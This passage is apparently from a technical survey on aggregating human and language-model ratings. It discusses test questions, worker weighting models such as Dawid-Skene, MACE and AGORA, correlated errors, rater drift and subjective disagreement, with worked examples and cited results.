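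A formula explains this result. With B ratings in total and m ratings per item, the variance of a system's average score is

(m v + e) / B

where v is the variance of quality between items and e is the variance of the workers' errors. The errors contribute e/B however the ratings are spread, while variation between items matters more when there are fewer items. Suppose that quality has a standard deviation of 15 points, errors have one of 20, and there are 300 ratings. The average score then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points with one rating per item and 1.9 with three. The formula assumes that errors are independent. If one worker rates a large share of a system's items, that worker's offset does not average out.

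Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) came to the same conclusion in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, using nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. They simulated repeated evaluations and checked how often significant differences found in one evaluation reappeared in another. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. They also recommend that the same person rate all systems' translations of a document, so that a strict rater affects every system equally. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared ways of spreading a fixed number of labels in 15 simulated settings. In every setting, spreading the labels over all items was better than concentrating them on fewer items, and the difference was significant in 14.

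Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached the opposite conclusion for a different purpose. They compared models by how closely the models' outputs match people's ratings, for instance of how toxic a comment is. For many measures, five to ten ratings per item were not enough, and with a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 per item could make the results more reproducible. In their setting, a model should also predict how people disagree, so each item needs enough ratings to show that disagreement.

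When each item gets only one rating, workers have no ordinary items in common, so agreement can't be used to assess them. Khashabi and colleagues therefore replace 10 percent of the items with test questions whose right answers are known. Half of these show a correct output, and the other half show the correct output for a different item, which looks plausible at a glance but is almost always wrong.

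GENIE's statistical model assumes two kinds of workers, noisy and regular. Within each kind, workers' probabilities of answering a test question correctly follow a beta distribution. The model uses a worker's number of correct answers to compute the probability that the worker is noisy. A version with fixed settings assumes that 5 percent of workers are noisy, and that noisy workers answer correctly 10 percent of the time on average and regular workers 95 percent. A worker who gets all five test questions wrong is noisy with probability 99.7 percent. This probability falls to 89 percent with one correct answer and 35 percent with two. The model flags a worker only if the probability is at least 99 percent.

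The version that GENIE uses learns these settings from the data. Khashabi and colleagues tested it in 25 simulated rounds of annotation.

| Test questions answered | Share of flagged workers who were noisy | Share of noisy workers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 100% | 15% |
| 5 to 14 | 100% | 77% |
| 15 or more | 100% | 100% |

The model excludes workers only after it has evidence. An alternative that started by treating every level of worker accuracy as equally likely caught 86 percent of the noisy workers within four questions (its recall), but only 56 percent of the workers it flagged were noisy (its precision, which is unrelated to a worker's precision).

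The simulation was an easy case because regular workers were right at least 95 percent of the time and noisy workers at most 50 percent. It included no workers who were right about 70 percent of the time, whose scores are worth keeping at a lower weight.

In GENIE's evaluation of German-to-English systems from WMT's 2021 campaign, Khashabi and colleagues removed 5 of 88 workers after reviewing the test results by hand. So few were noisy probably because workers needed 5,000 completed tasks, a 99 percent approval rate and a pass in a qualification test to join. Removing even a few can matter, because noisy workers had completed up to half of the tasks in earlier trials.

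### What to choose and what it costs

For ranking systems, one rating per item with test questions is usually the better choice. A GENIE evaluation of 800 sentence-level items costs about $600, or $0.75 per item, with workers paid more than $15 an hour. Collecting fifteen ratings per item would cost $9,000 at the same rate. If about 10 percent of items are test questions, a worker has to complete roughly 150 items to answer 15 test questions, so this approach suits campaigns in which each worker rates many items.

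If the scores of individual items matter, for example to check an automatic metric sentence by sentence, each item needs several ratings, and weighting workers makes better use of those ratings than excluding workers does. Graham and colleagues paid $369, not counting Amazon's fee, for the 410 Spanish-to-English batches they accepted, or 2.4 cents for each score they used. A model that used every accepted batch would have lowered this to 1.1 cents, although the additional scores would have been less precise on average.

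Test questions have drawbacks besides taking up places in the task. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that known answers are hard to obtain for many crowdsourced tasks, and that workers learn to recognise questions from a small pool. Some checks also cannot expose a worker who hands the task to a chatbot, because language models can now pass them. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24 percent of crowdworkers passed a deliberately simple attention check, while the models Gemma3 and o3-mini both passed.

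Testing workers before the main task avoids paying for ratings that nobody will use. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) gave 200 Mechanical Turk workers a qualification test and an hour-long endurance task, and 12 passed both. The eight who then completed a summary-rating task reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.534. Another 276 workers did the same task untested, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those whom MACE estimated to be competent, which gave an alpha of 0.380. This method cost $175 per worker, compared with $27 for testing beforehand. Part of the saving came from low pay, since the qualification test paid about $2 an hour. Both methods exclude workers, so the experiment does not show how well weighting would have done.

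Agreement did not guarantee accuracy either. On 50 questions that experts also answered, the correlation with the experts was 0.03 for workers tested beforehand and 0.10 for those selected with MACE, though both figures are very uncertain.

Combining exclusion and weighting is sensible when a crowd includes both random clickers and people who are merely less consistent. A model with normal errors describes the less consistent workers reasonably well but can fail badly on random clickers. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) uses both methods for questions about how long everyday events last. The researchers collected five answers per task, repeatedly discarded the worker with the lowest estimated competence, and used MACE to weight the rest, reaching a final alpha of 0.68. Removing people who disagree tends to raise alpha whether or not they are wrong, so test questions are a safer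 basis for exclusion. The threshold should be as strict as GENIE's, because weighting can deal with borderline workers.

If everyone rates the same control items, those items also connect workers who have no other items in common. WMT's 2025 campaign included a shared task of this kind. If a worker's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7, ten shared items are enough to estimate that worker's leniency offset with a standard deviation of about 0.22. A campaign with one rating per ordinary item can therefore still correct for leniency.

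## How much closer to the truth calibrated scores come

Weighting workers is worth the effort only if the resulting scores come closer to latent quality than a plain average of the same ratings. Since nobody can observe latent quality, researchers compare both with a substitute, such as expert labels or the average of many more ratings.

### Five ratings per translation

Mathur and colleagues tested their model on the Turkish-to-English translations from WMT's 2016 campaign. Of the 256 workers, 67.58 percent had failed the control-item tests, but each of the 560 translations had at least 15 ratings from workers who had passed. Mathur and colleagues treated the mean of 15 of these ratings, standardised for each worker, as the translation's true score. They then estimated each translation's quality from one rating, then from gradually more workers' ratings, and used Pearson's r to measure how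 closely the estimates followed the true scores. Pearson's r is 1 if two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

The model was consistently more accurate than the mean of the standardised scores. With five workers per translation, it reached r = 0.72, compared with 0.65 for the mean.

A standard formula converts this difference into ratings. If m workers with independent errors rate each item, the plain average has

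r² = 1 / (1 + ν/m)

where ν is the error variance of one rating divided by the variance of quality. An r of 0.65 from five ratings implies that ν is about 6.8, so a plain average would need 7.4 ratings to reach 0.72. The model therefore saved about a third of the ratings. The advantage would shrink as ratings accumulate. With fifteen ratings per translation, the same formula gives 0.83 for the plain average and 0.87 for a method that is equally efficient.

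The difference between the model and the mean is unlikely to be due to which translations happened to be selected. For 560 translations, the 95 percent intervals are roughly 0.60 to 0.70 for the mean and 0.68 to 0.76 for the model. The difference is more certain than the overlap between these intervals suggests, because both methods scored the same translations.

With five workers per translation, the model was already learning which workers were strict and which were erratic. Its estimate was badly wrong for one worker, who gave 0 to every translation in one batch and mostly 100 to the rest.

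### Which way the design leans

The mean of 15 ratings, used here in place of the truth, has errors of its own, which lower both correlations and make the model's advantage look smaller. If that mean correlates at 0.9 with latent quality, for example, the true correlations are 0.72 for the plain average and 0.80 for the model, and a plain average would need 8.2 ratings to match the model.

Using standardised scores as the truth slightly favours the standardised mean. The 560 translations fill exactly eight batches of 70, so many workers probably rated the same batch. Standardising removes any difference in average quality between batches, and this error affects both the truth and the standardised mean. The error should be small, because the standard deviation of average quality across random batches of 70 is only 0.12 times that of single translations.

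Taking the truth from accepted workers favours the model, because workers were accepted based on control items, which the model also uses and the standardised mean does not. Mathur and colleagues do not say whether they kept the five ratings separate from the 15 used to determine the truth. Any overlap would raise both correlations, probably the model's more, since the model tends to give accepted workers more weight.

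The paper also does not say whether the standardised mean included workers who had failed the tests, but it probably did. Five scores drawn from the 15 used to compute the truth would correlate with it at 0.58 even if every score were random, so 0.65 would be very low for accepted workers alone. If the mean did include workers who had failed, the experiment did not compare the model with WMT's procedure, which discards those workers first. With only a third of workers passing, five ratings would include an average of 1.6 from accepted workers, and about 14 percent of translations would have none.

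Mathur and colleagues chose this dataset because it had so many poor workers, so the gain is larger than it would be with an ordinary crowd. Such crowds still exist. In the study by Haq and colleagues, only 42 of 225 workers passed. The experiment tested a single language pair, which could push the result in either direction. It also changed the offsets, the precisions and the constraints on control items together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each.

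### Majority vote on nineteen datasets

The evidence is broader for labels than for slider scores. For labels, the equivalent of the plain average is majority vote, which picks the most common label. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn compared majority vote with nine other existing methods and two versions of their Bayesian Weighted Average. They used 19 datasets with 3 to 39 labels per item, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of tweets, checking facts about public figures and spotting ducks in photographs.

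Averaged over the datasets, majority vote was right 81.96 percent of the time. The Bayesian Weighted Average and an older method that estimates a confusion matrix for each worker tied for the highest accuracy, at 83.52 percent, which is about 9 percent fewer errors than majority vote. Dawid-Skene reached 83.09 percent, and two methods did worse than majority vote.

Only the Bayesian Weighted Average beat majority vote at the 0.025 significance level, with p-values of about 0.02 for both versions. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Li, Rubinstein and Cohn ran eleven such tests and chose the strength of their model's prior after looking at its accuracy on the same datasets. Some of the datasets also overlap, including one that combines two others.

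They attribute majority vote's success to the kind of data researchers usually collect. Real datasets often have at least five labels per item and mostly good workers, whereas most studies of aggregation concentrate on items with three labels or fewer, or on crowds with many spammers. If five workers are each right 80 percent of the time and make errors independently, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. With nine workers the figure is 98 percent, which leaves little for weighting to improve.

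Confusion matrices helped on three datasets where workers' accuracy differed greatly between categories. They did poorly where there were too few labels to estimate every worker's matrix, or where some categories were rare.

A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) separates the effect of weighting annotators by reliability from that of modelling their error patterns. The basic version has twelve annotators, including two adversaries who give wrong answers more often than chance. Without the adversaries, reliability weighting changed accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points compared with majority vote, while Dawid-Skene improved it by 3.0 to 3.5 points. When the adversaries were included and annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, Dawid-Skene's lead over majority vote grew to between 8.7 and 10.8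 points.

Weighting workers has more opportunity to improve slider scores than votes. Weights change the result of a vote only when they overturn the majority, whereas every worker's error shifts an average. The small gains on labels are therefore consistent with the larger gain on Turkish translations.

### When separate estimates overfit

Paun and colleagues compared majority vote with six Bayesian models on four datasets. Three came from Mechanical Turk and had ten labels per item. Workers chose the sense of a word, decided whether one sentence follows from another, or put events in order. The fourth came from the game Phrase Detectives. The table gives the share of labels that matched the experts'.

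| Model | Word sense | Entailment | Event order | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Same ability for all workers | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Item difficulty only | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 | not fitted |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MACE | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Hierarchical Dawid-Skene | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Worker ability and item difficulty | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 | not fitted |

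The choice of method made no difference on two of the datasets. On the other two, the models that describe individual workers did best. On Phrase Detectives, Dawid-Skene made half as many errors as majority vote. The hierarchical version gained little there because the game had two distinct groups of players.

Paun and colleagues also tested how well each model predicts hidden labels. They divided every worker's labels into five parts, hid one part at a time, and calculated the probability that the model gave to the hidden labels. On the word-sense data, estimating every worker separately gave worse predictions than treating all workers alike. Their results imply a typical probability of 0.89 per label for Dawid-Skene, which estimates workers separately, 0.93 for the model that treats them alike, and 0.94 for hierarchical Dawid-Skene.

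This is overfitting, and it happened because half of the 34 workers had labelled 20 items or fewer. With three word senses, each worker's confusion matrix has six free entries. Suppose a worker has seen only two items with a rare sense and labelled both correctly. Under the uniform prior that Paun and colleagues used, the estimated probability of getting the next one right is

(2 + 1) / (2 + 3) = 0.6

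Every worker in this dataset was more than 95 percent accurate, and a hierarchical prior brings the estimated accuracy much closer to that figure. The overfitting did not affect the inferred word senses, because ten good workers rarely leave any doubt about an item. The inferred senses were 99 percent correct under every model.

### The price of learning reliabilities

*AGORA* provides a theory of when weighting starts to improve accuracy, measured by the squared correlation between the estimated scores and latent quality. The raters in this theory are language models, and each rates every item.

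An analyst who knew every rater's true parameters could calculate the most accurate scores possible from the ratings. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the parameters from N items, and errors in those estimates reduce accuracy by about κ/N, where κ depends on the raters and on how many parameters each of them has. The errors shrink only in proportion to 1/√N, but the loss of accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/N, because a small departure from the best weights reduces accuracy in proportion to its square.

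The plain mean has no parameters to estimate, but it falls short of the best accuracy by a fixed amount Δ, however many items there are. Weighting is therefore more accurate on average when

κ/N < Δ, or N > κ/Δ

*AGORA* calculates how much closer calibrated scores come to the truth in a simplified model where a standardised rating equals rθ + e. Here θ is latent quality, e is random error, and r is the rater's reliability, a number between 0 and 1 that equals the correlation between the rater's scores and latent quality.

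Suppose five raters all have a reliability of 0.6. Equal weights are then best, so the plain mean has the highest possible accuracy, 0.738. A program that estimates the reliabilities will still get different values by chance and weight the raters unequally. The formula in *AGORA* gives κ = 1.32, so with 50 items accuracy falls by about 1.32/50 = 0.026, to 0.711. With 500 items the loss is 0.003.

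The table below applies the same formulas to raters who differ more. In each row the five reliabilities are evenly spaced and average 0.6.

| Reliabilities | Best possible accuracy | Plain mean | Δ | Break-even items | Items for a 90% chance of beating the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.60 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0 | never | never |
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.741 | 0.738 | 0.003 | 435 | 850 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.751 | 0.739 | 0.012 | 109 | 212 |
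| 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.793 | 0.744 | 0.049 | 27 | 53 |

Doubling the spread of the reliabilities cuts the number of items needed by three quarters. For small datasets, the formulas slightly overestimate how often weighting beats the mean. For the raters in the last row, they predict 55 percent of the time with 25 items and 99 percent with 100, but in 4,000 simulated datasets the figures were 47 and 96 percent.

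The number of raters also matters. At the relative spread in the last row, three raters need about 48 items to break even and ten need about 20, but Δ falls from 0.059 with three raters to 0.032 with ten because a large panel's errors mostly cancel anyway. With two raters, this simplified model cannot estimate separate reliabilities, because the raters' scores have only one correlation, which equals the product of the two reliabilities, and many pairs of numbers have the same product.

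Models with more parameters have a higher κ. In one simulated setting with five raters and a five-point scale, κ was 3.8 for a version of the graded-response model that *AGORA* uses and 45.7 for Dawid-Skene. Dawid-Skene would therefore need twelve times as many items to reach the same accuracy, even when its assumptions are correct.

### Language models as raters

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, had already applied a Bayesian Dawid-Skene model to language models as judges. They wanted to estimate how often people would prefer one system's output to another's. If this true win rate is p, and a judge agrees with people in a share q₀ of the first system's wins and q₁ of the second's, the judge will report a win rate of

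p q₀ + (1 − p)(1 − q₁)

With a true win rate of p = 0.80 and judge accuracies of q₀ = 0.70 and q₁ = 0.65, the judge's observed win rate is 0.63. If the analyst knows q₀ and q₁, reversing the formula recovers 0.80. Estimating them from the judges' agreement alone gave mixed results. Compared with the uncorrected win rate, the average error fell from 0.167 to 0.125 on the summaries of the SummEval dataset, but rose from 0.079 to 0.129 on the stories of HANNA and from 0.162 to 0.190 on the instructions of MT-Bench. On the other three datasets the error stayed the same or fell. The judges for SummEval and HANNA were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are weak by current standards, each with three different prompts. The Dawid-Skene model assumes that judges err independently, but one model given three prompts probably repeats many of its errors. Having people judge about 30 percent of the comparisons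 was generally enough to make the correction reliable.

*AGORA* tested its method on newer language models, drawing 100 random panels of five from a pool of ten that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It compared the panels' combined scores with human ratings of summaries (SummEval), chat replies (Topical-Chat) and English-to-German translations (WMT22). The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of the scores themselves.

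| Method | SummEval: 50 items | SummEval: all 1,600 | Topical-Chat: 50 items | Topical-Chat: all 360 | WMT22: 50 items | WMT22: all 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.718 | 0.705 | 0.439 | 0.438 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

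As the theory predicts, Dawid-Skene did worse than the plain mean on 50 items and better on the full datasets. AGORA came first everywhere, but its gains over the mean were small, between 0.005 and 0.027. The gain of 0.005 on the full WMT22 data is real, since AGORA beat the mean in every panel, but it hardly matters in practice. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest of the five scores, achieved more than half of AGORA's gain on SummEval without estimating anything.

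The gains were largest where the raters differed most. On SummEval, each model's average correlation with the rest of its panel varied about twice as much, relative to its mean, as on WMT22. Adding raters who scored at random made AGORA's advantage over the plain mean much larger. When eight of them joined a panel of five or seven models with 50 items to rate, the plain mean's correlation on SummEval fell from 0.523 to 0.410, while AGORA's fell only from 0.550 to 0.548. A crowd in which two thirds of workers fail a screening test is more like this mixed panel than a panel of competent models.

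### How many ratings make weighting worthwhile

In *AGORA*, every rater rates every item, so N is also the number of ratings per rater. A crowdworker rates only some of the items, so how well a worker's precision can be estimated depends mainly on the number of ratings from that worker, not on the size of the dataset.

A proof in *AGORA* makes it possible to adapt the break-even calculation. If the weights have random relative errors with variance c², the error variance of the weighted average is 1 + c² times the minimum. For a precision estimated from n ratings, c² is about 2/n. Now suppose that half of the workers have errors with a standard deviation k times as large as the other half's. Equal weights then raise the error variance by a share

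V = (k − 1/k)² / 4

and weighting pays when 2/n is less than V, or n > 2/V.

| k | Extra error variance with equal weights | Ratings per worker needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | none | weighting never pays |
| 1.2 | 3% | 60 |
| 1.5 | 17% | 12 |
| 2.0 | 56% | 4 |

Workers who complete one WMT batch of 70 translations provide enough data for separate weights if their errors differ by a factor of about 1.2 or more. With ten ratings each, the factor has to be at least 1.5, and with five, at least 1.8. If weighting alone produced the gain on the Turkish data, workers' errors there would differ by a factor of about 1.9.

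These are minimum figures, because they assume that the analyst can compare each score with the item's true quality. With three ratings per item, the consensus is uncertain, so each worker needs to rate more items. A prior reduces the number needed by pulling the workers' estimated precisions closer together. The prior in the 2018 model counts as much as four ratings, so it hardly changes the estimate for a worker with 70. A hierarchical prior can become much stronger when the data show little variation between workers, and then weighting equally precise workers loses almost no accuracy.

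The absolute gain from calibration is usually largest when each item has about three to ten ratings. With only one rating, there are no other workers' scores to weight it against, so the worker's estimated precision only determines how far the estimate shrinks towards the mean. By fifty ratings, a plain average is nearly as good.

The analyst can estimate how much workers vary in reliability without knowing the truth. For five raters who all rated the same items, *AGORA* suggests computing each rater's average correlation with the others and dividing the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. Multiplying this ratio by 4/3 gives the relative spread of the reliabilities, which is 0.24 in the last row of the table of reliabilities. In a crowd where two workers may share only ten items, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, which makes equally reliable workers look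 very different. A test on hidden ratings, like the one by Paun and colleagues, is safer there. If separate precisions predict a worker's hidden ratings no better than one shared precision, the shared precision is sufficient.

Estimating a worker's offset takes fewer ratings than estimating their precision. An offset estimated from n ratings has variance σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the worker's errors. If offsets have a standard deviation of ω across workers, subtracting the estimates improves on raw scores once n exceeds σ²/ω². When σ is 20 points and ω is 10, that takes more than four ratings per worker.

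## How the model fails and how to notice

Weighting workers by precision assumes that their errors are independent. If most workers share an error, the model assigns the lowest precision to those who avoid it.

### Agreement mistaken for accuracy

Length is a common source of shared error. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), controlling for length substantially changes the ranking of language models in crowdsourced comparisons.

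Suppose five workers rate the same 70 chatbot answers, half of them long and half short. Length is unrelated to quality, which has a standard deviation of 0.7. Four of the workers add 0.5 to every long answer's rating and subtract 0.5 from every short one's, while the fifth ignores length. All five also make independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error variance is therefore 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for each of the four and 0.25 for the fifth. With all offsets at zero, the variational updates described earlier converge to the estimates in the second row.

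| | Each of the four | Dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| True precision | 2 | 4 |
| Estimated precision | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Weight in a plain average | 20% | 20% |
| Weight in the calibrated average | 22% | 13% |
| Best possible weight | 11% | 56% |

The consensus includes most of the length bonus, so the four workers are close to it and the dissenter is not. If a long and a short answer are equally good, the plain average puts them 0.80 apart and the calibrated average puts them 0.87 apart. The calibrated scores' error relative to latent quality has a standard deviation of 0.49, compared with 0.46 for the plain average and 0.37 for the best weights. The model reports a posterior standard deviation of only 0.24, about half the actual error.

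Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this loss as an effective number of raters,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the raters' errors. In the example, the errors of the four workers correlate at 0.5, so together they are worth 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent workers. Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation among language models that judged pairs of answers. For ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, it was 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4. In up to 28 percent of comparisons, a test that treated all votes as independent found a significant difference between systems, while a test that counted each pair of answers once did not.

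Models for labels have the same weakness. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three raters, two of whom share mistakes. In this case, a method that assumes independence picks the wrong label even when it starts with each rater's correct accuracy. Human raters can share mistakes through their training, and *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (2026) warns that belonging to the same institution is enough to make their consensus overconfident.

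An analyst can look for shared errors by correlating each worker's residuals with features that should not matter, such as length. In the example, the correlation is −0.65 for the dissenter and +0.20 for each of the others. The workers therefore treat length differently, but an analyst cannot tell from the correlations who is right. If all five rewarded length equally, the analyst could not detect the error from the residuals.

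Evidence from outside the crowd can reveal errors that workers share. Control items can pair a concise answer with a padded version that experts consider no better. Workers who consistently prefer the padded version are rewarding length. Items with known answers also allow a direct test of Dawid-Skene. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses two raters' estimated error rates to set a ceiling on how often both can accept the same false claim. If they exceed this ceiling, they share errors and the estimated rates are too low.

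### Separating quality from ideology

Sometimes the analyst can model the shared influence itself. Community Notes is a programme on the social network X in which users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. Many raters favour notes that suit their politics. In the notation used for the 2018 model, with i for the note and j for the rater, the programme's model is

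score = m + β_j + μ_i + γ_j δ_i + error

Here m is the overall average, β_j is the rater's offset and μ_i is the note's quality. The model also uses the ratings to estimate each rater's position, γ_j, and each note's position, δ_i, on a single axis. The product γ_jδ_i is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. If only raters on one side like a note, the product accounts for most of its support and the estimated quality stays low.

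The model gives every rater equal influence on a note's estimated quality. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) considered weighting raters by their error variance, as the 2018 model does, but these weights rose sharply with ideological extremity. A committed partisan's ratings are easy to predict from the product γ_j δ_i, so the residuals are small and the weight is large. Raters who call every note helpful are just as predictable, because their offset explains all their ratings.

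Goyal and colleagues instead multiply quality by a slope ρ_j for each rater. Let d_ij be the rating after subtracting the average, the offset and the ideological term. The estimate of quality is then approximately

Σ ρ_j d_ij / (λ + Σ ρ_j²)

where λ sets the strength of the pull towards zero. A rater gains influence only if d_ij rises and falls with the estimated quality of the notes. Compared with the 2018 model, this adds a second explanation for agreement and the missing slope. Knowles and Lo's worker who stayed between 83 and 87 would have a slope near zero and almost no influence.

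The slopes appear to describe something real about raters. Goyal and colleagues used 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, split each rater's ratings in half, and estimated the slope from each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.89 for raters with at least 500 ratings, but at 0.50 for raters with 50 to 100, which is about as many as one WMT batch supplies. The new model needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. But accuracy here means closeness to each model's own later estimate, so a model that was consistently wrong could also do well.

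Goyal and colleagues discuss the objection that the slope rewards conformity. They answer that a lone expert who spots a flaw gains influence once later raters agree. That can happen on a social network, where information spreads, but is less likely in a translation campaign whose workers never see one another's scores.

A second axis would not settle the five-worker example either. The model fits the ratings equally well whether four workers add a bonus for length or one worker subtracts it, so which version counts as quality would depend on the priors.

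### The erratic worker

Mathur and colleagues describe a "pathologically bad" worker who gave 0 to one whole batch and mostly 100 to the rest. A single offset for this worker is around 50. After the model subtracts it, the scores are about 50 points too low in the first batch and 50 too high in the rest.

If the scores in the whole dataset have a standard deviation of 30 points, these errors imply a precision of about 0.36. Alongside four workers with a precision of 2 each, the erratic worker would get 4 percent of the weight and move the two batches apart by about 0.13 units. That shift is tolerable, but keeping it that small requires a good estimate of the worker's precision. When the available ratings come mostly from one batch, the estimated offset accounts for the zeros, and the worker looks strict but consistent.

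Giving each worker a separate offset for every batch, an obvious remedy, makes things worse when a worker reads nothing and gives nearly the same score throughout a batch. Subtracting the batch's offset leaves residuals no larger than the differences in quality between translations, so the model would estimate a respectable precision for that worker.

An analyst can detect this behaviour by computing each worker's standard deviation of scores within each batch and the difference between their batch means. Randomly assigned batches of 70 translations differ very little in average quality, so a gap of nearly 100 points must come from the worker. The analyst should exclude such ratings or use a model that allows for batches scored without reading, as MACE allows for spamming.

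### Drift in people and in models

The 2018 model gives each worker a constant offset, so it cannot represent a worker whose leniency changes. Suppose a worker starts a batch 10 points too lenient, gradually becomes stricter, and ends 10 points too strict. The average offset is zero. If the worker's random errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, the drift lowers the estimated precision by only 13 percent, so neither the offset nor the precision looks unusual. If the worker rates all of system A's translations in the first half of the batch and all of system B's in the second, A gains 10 points relative to B.

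Human raters' accuracy can fall during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people labelling small photographs, who were right 94.9 percent of the time on average. The accuracy of 18 annotators fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second half of their session. Two drifting annotators chosen for closer study had passed the attention checks. Labelling speed is a poor indicator of label quality. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but fast and slow labels were about equally likely to agree with those of other annotators.

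A better check is to plot each worker's residuals in the order the worker gave the scores. For the drifting worker above, the two halves of the batch differ by 10 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. Among 256 steady workers, about a dozen would exceed two standard errors by chance, so a single case is weak evidence of drift.

Hidden repeats are another check. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which items they found annoying and saw 80 of them twice. One gave the same label both times to 61 of the 80, and the other to 67. One annotator labelled 5.6 percent of recent items "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second, which they labelled on another day. The items came in random order, the easiest protection against such a change, so it affected all groups of items alike and did less harm to comparisons between groups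 than to absolute rates.

A change of reviewers can look like drift in the system. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied reviewers who scored recordings of an AI system conducting job interviews. One reviewer worked alone until a second joined in May and took over about half of each batch. The second reviewer was 0.79 standard deviations stricter, which lowered the batch averages by about 0.4 and hid most of the system's improvement. After correcting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the system had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026. The correction works because the reviewers overlapped, but it assumes that their severity stayed constant. If both had become stricter at the same rate, the ratings would look the same as if the system had got worse.

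When the rater is a language model, an update can abruptly change its severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, preregistered hypotheses and analyses, then had 12 models score 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1000 and another 1,400 essays in English. On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 below, a range of 219 points. The models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so they did not reveal these differences in severity. On the English essays, two trained people differed in average severity by at most 1 percent of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent.

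All five comparisons between an older and a newer model showed a shift in severity.

| Change of model | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

Newer models have since replaced several of these, but each version still needs its own offset, as if it were a new worker. Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement with people stays the same. However, agreement also changed in four of the five comparisons.

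Sunkavalli also tested remedies outside the registered plan. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time, while detecting the smallest shift required about 100 essays. Subtracting an offset estimated from 100 human-scored essays lowered the typical error from 191 points to 160. Much of the remaining error comes from disagreement about individual essays, which no offset can remove. On two of the four English essay tasks, the models also scored weak essays more generously than strong ones, so the correction would need a slope as well as an offset.

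### When people really disagree

All the models so far assume that an item has one true quality. This is usually a reasonable approximation for translations, but whether a joke is funny or a comment is offensive may depend on the reader.

Suppose 70 percent of raters would give a joke 90 points and the others 30, and the two groups disagree just as strongly about other jokes, sometimes in the opposite direction. The average for this joke is 72, which is 18 points from the majority's rating and 42 from the minority's. If the analyst weights raters by one divided by their squared errors, each member of the majority counts 5.4 times as much as a member of the minority. After one round of reweighting, the estimate rises from 72 to 86 because the model treats the minority's different taste as rating error.

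Repeated items help distinguish a worker's stable opinions from noise. When a worker scores the same items twice, half the variance of the difference between the two scores is the variance of the worker's random error. If the worker's residual variance is much larger than this error variance, most of their disagreement with the crowd is consistent. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) cites research that recommends measuring workers' agreement with themselves on subjective tasks, where agreement between people is a weak measure of quality. Workers may still be consistently wrong, so it helps to ask some of them for their reasons.

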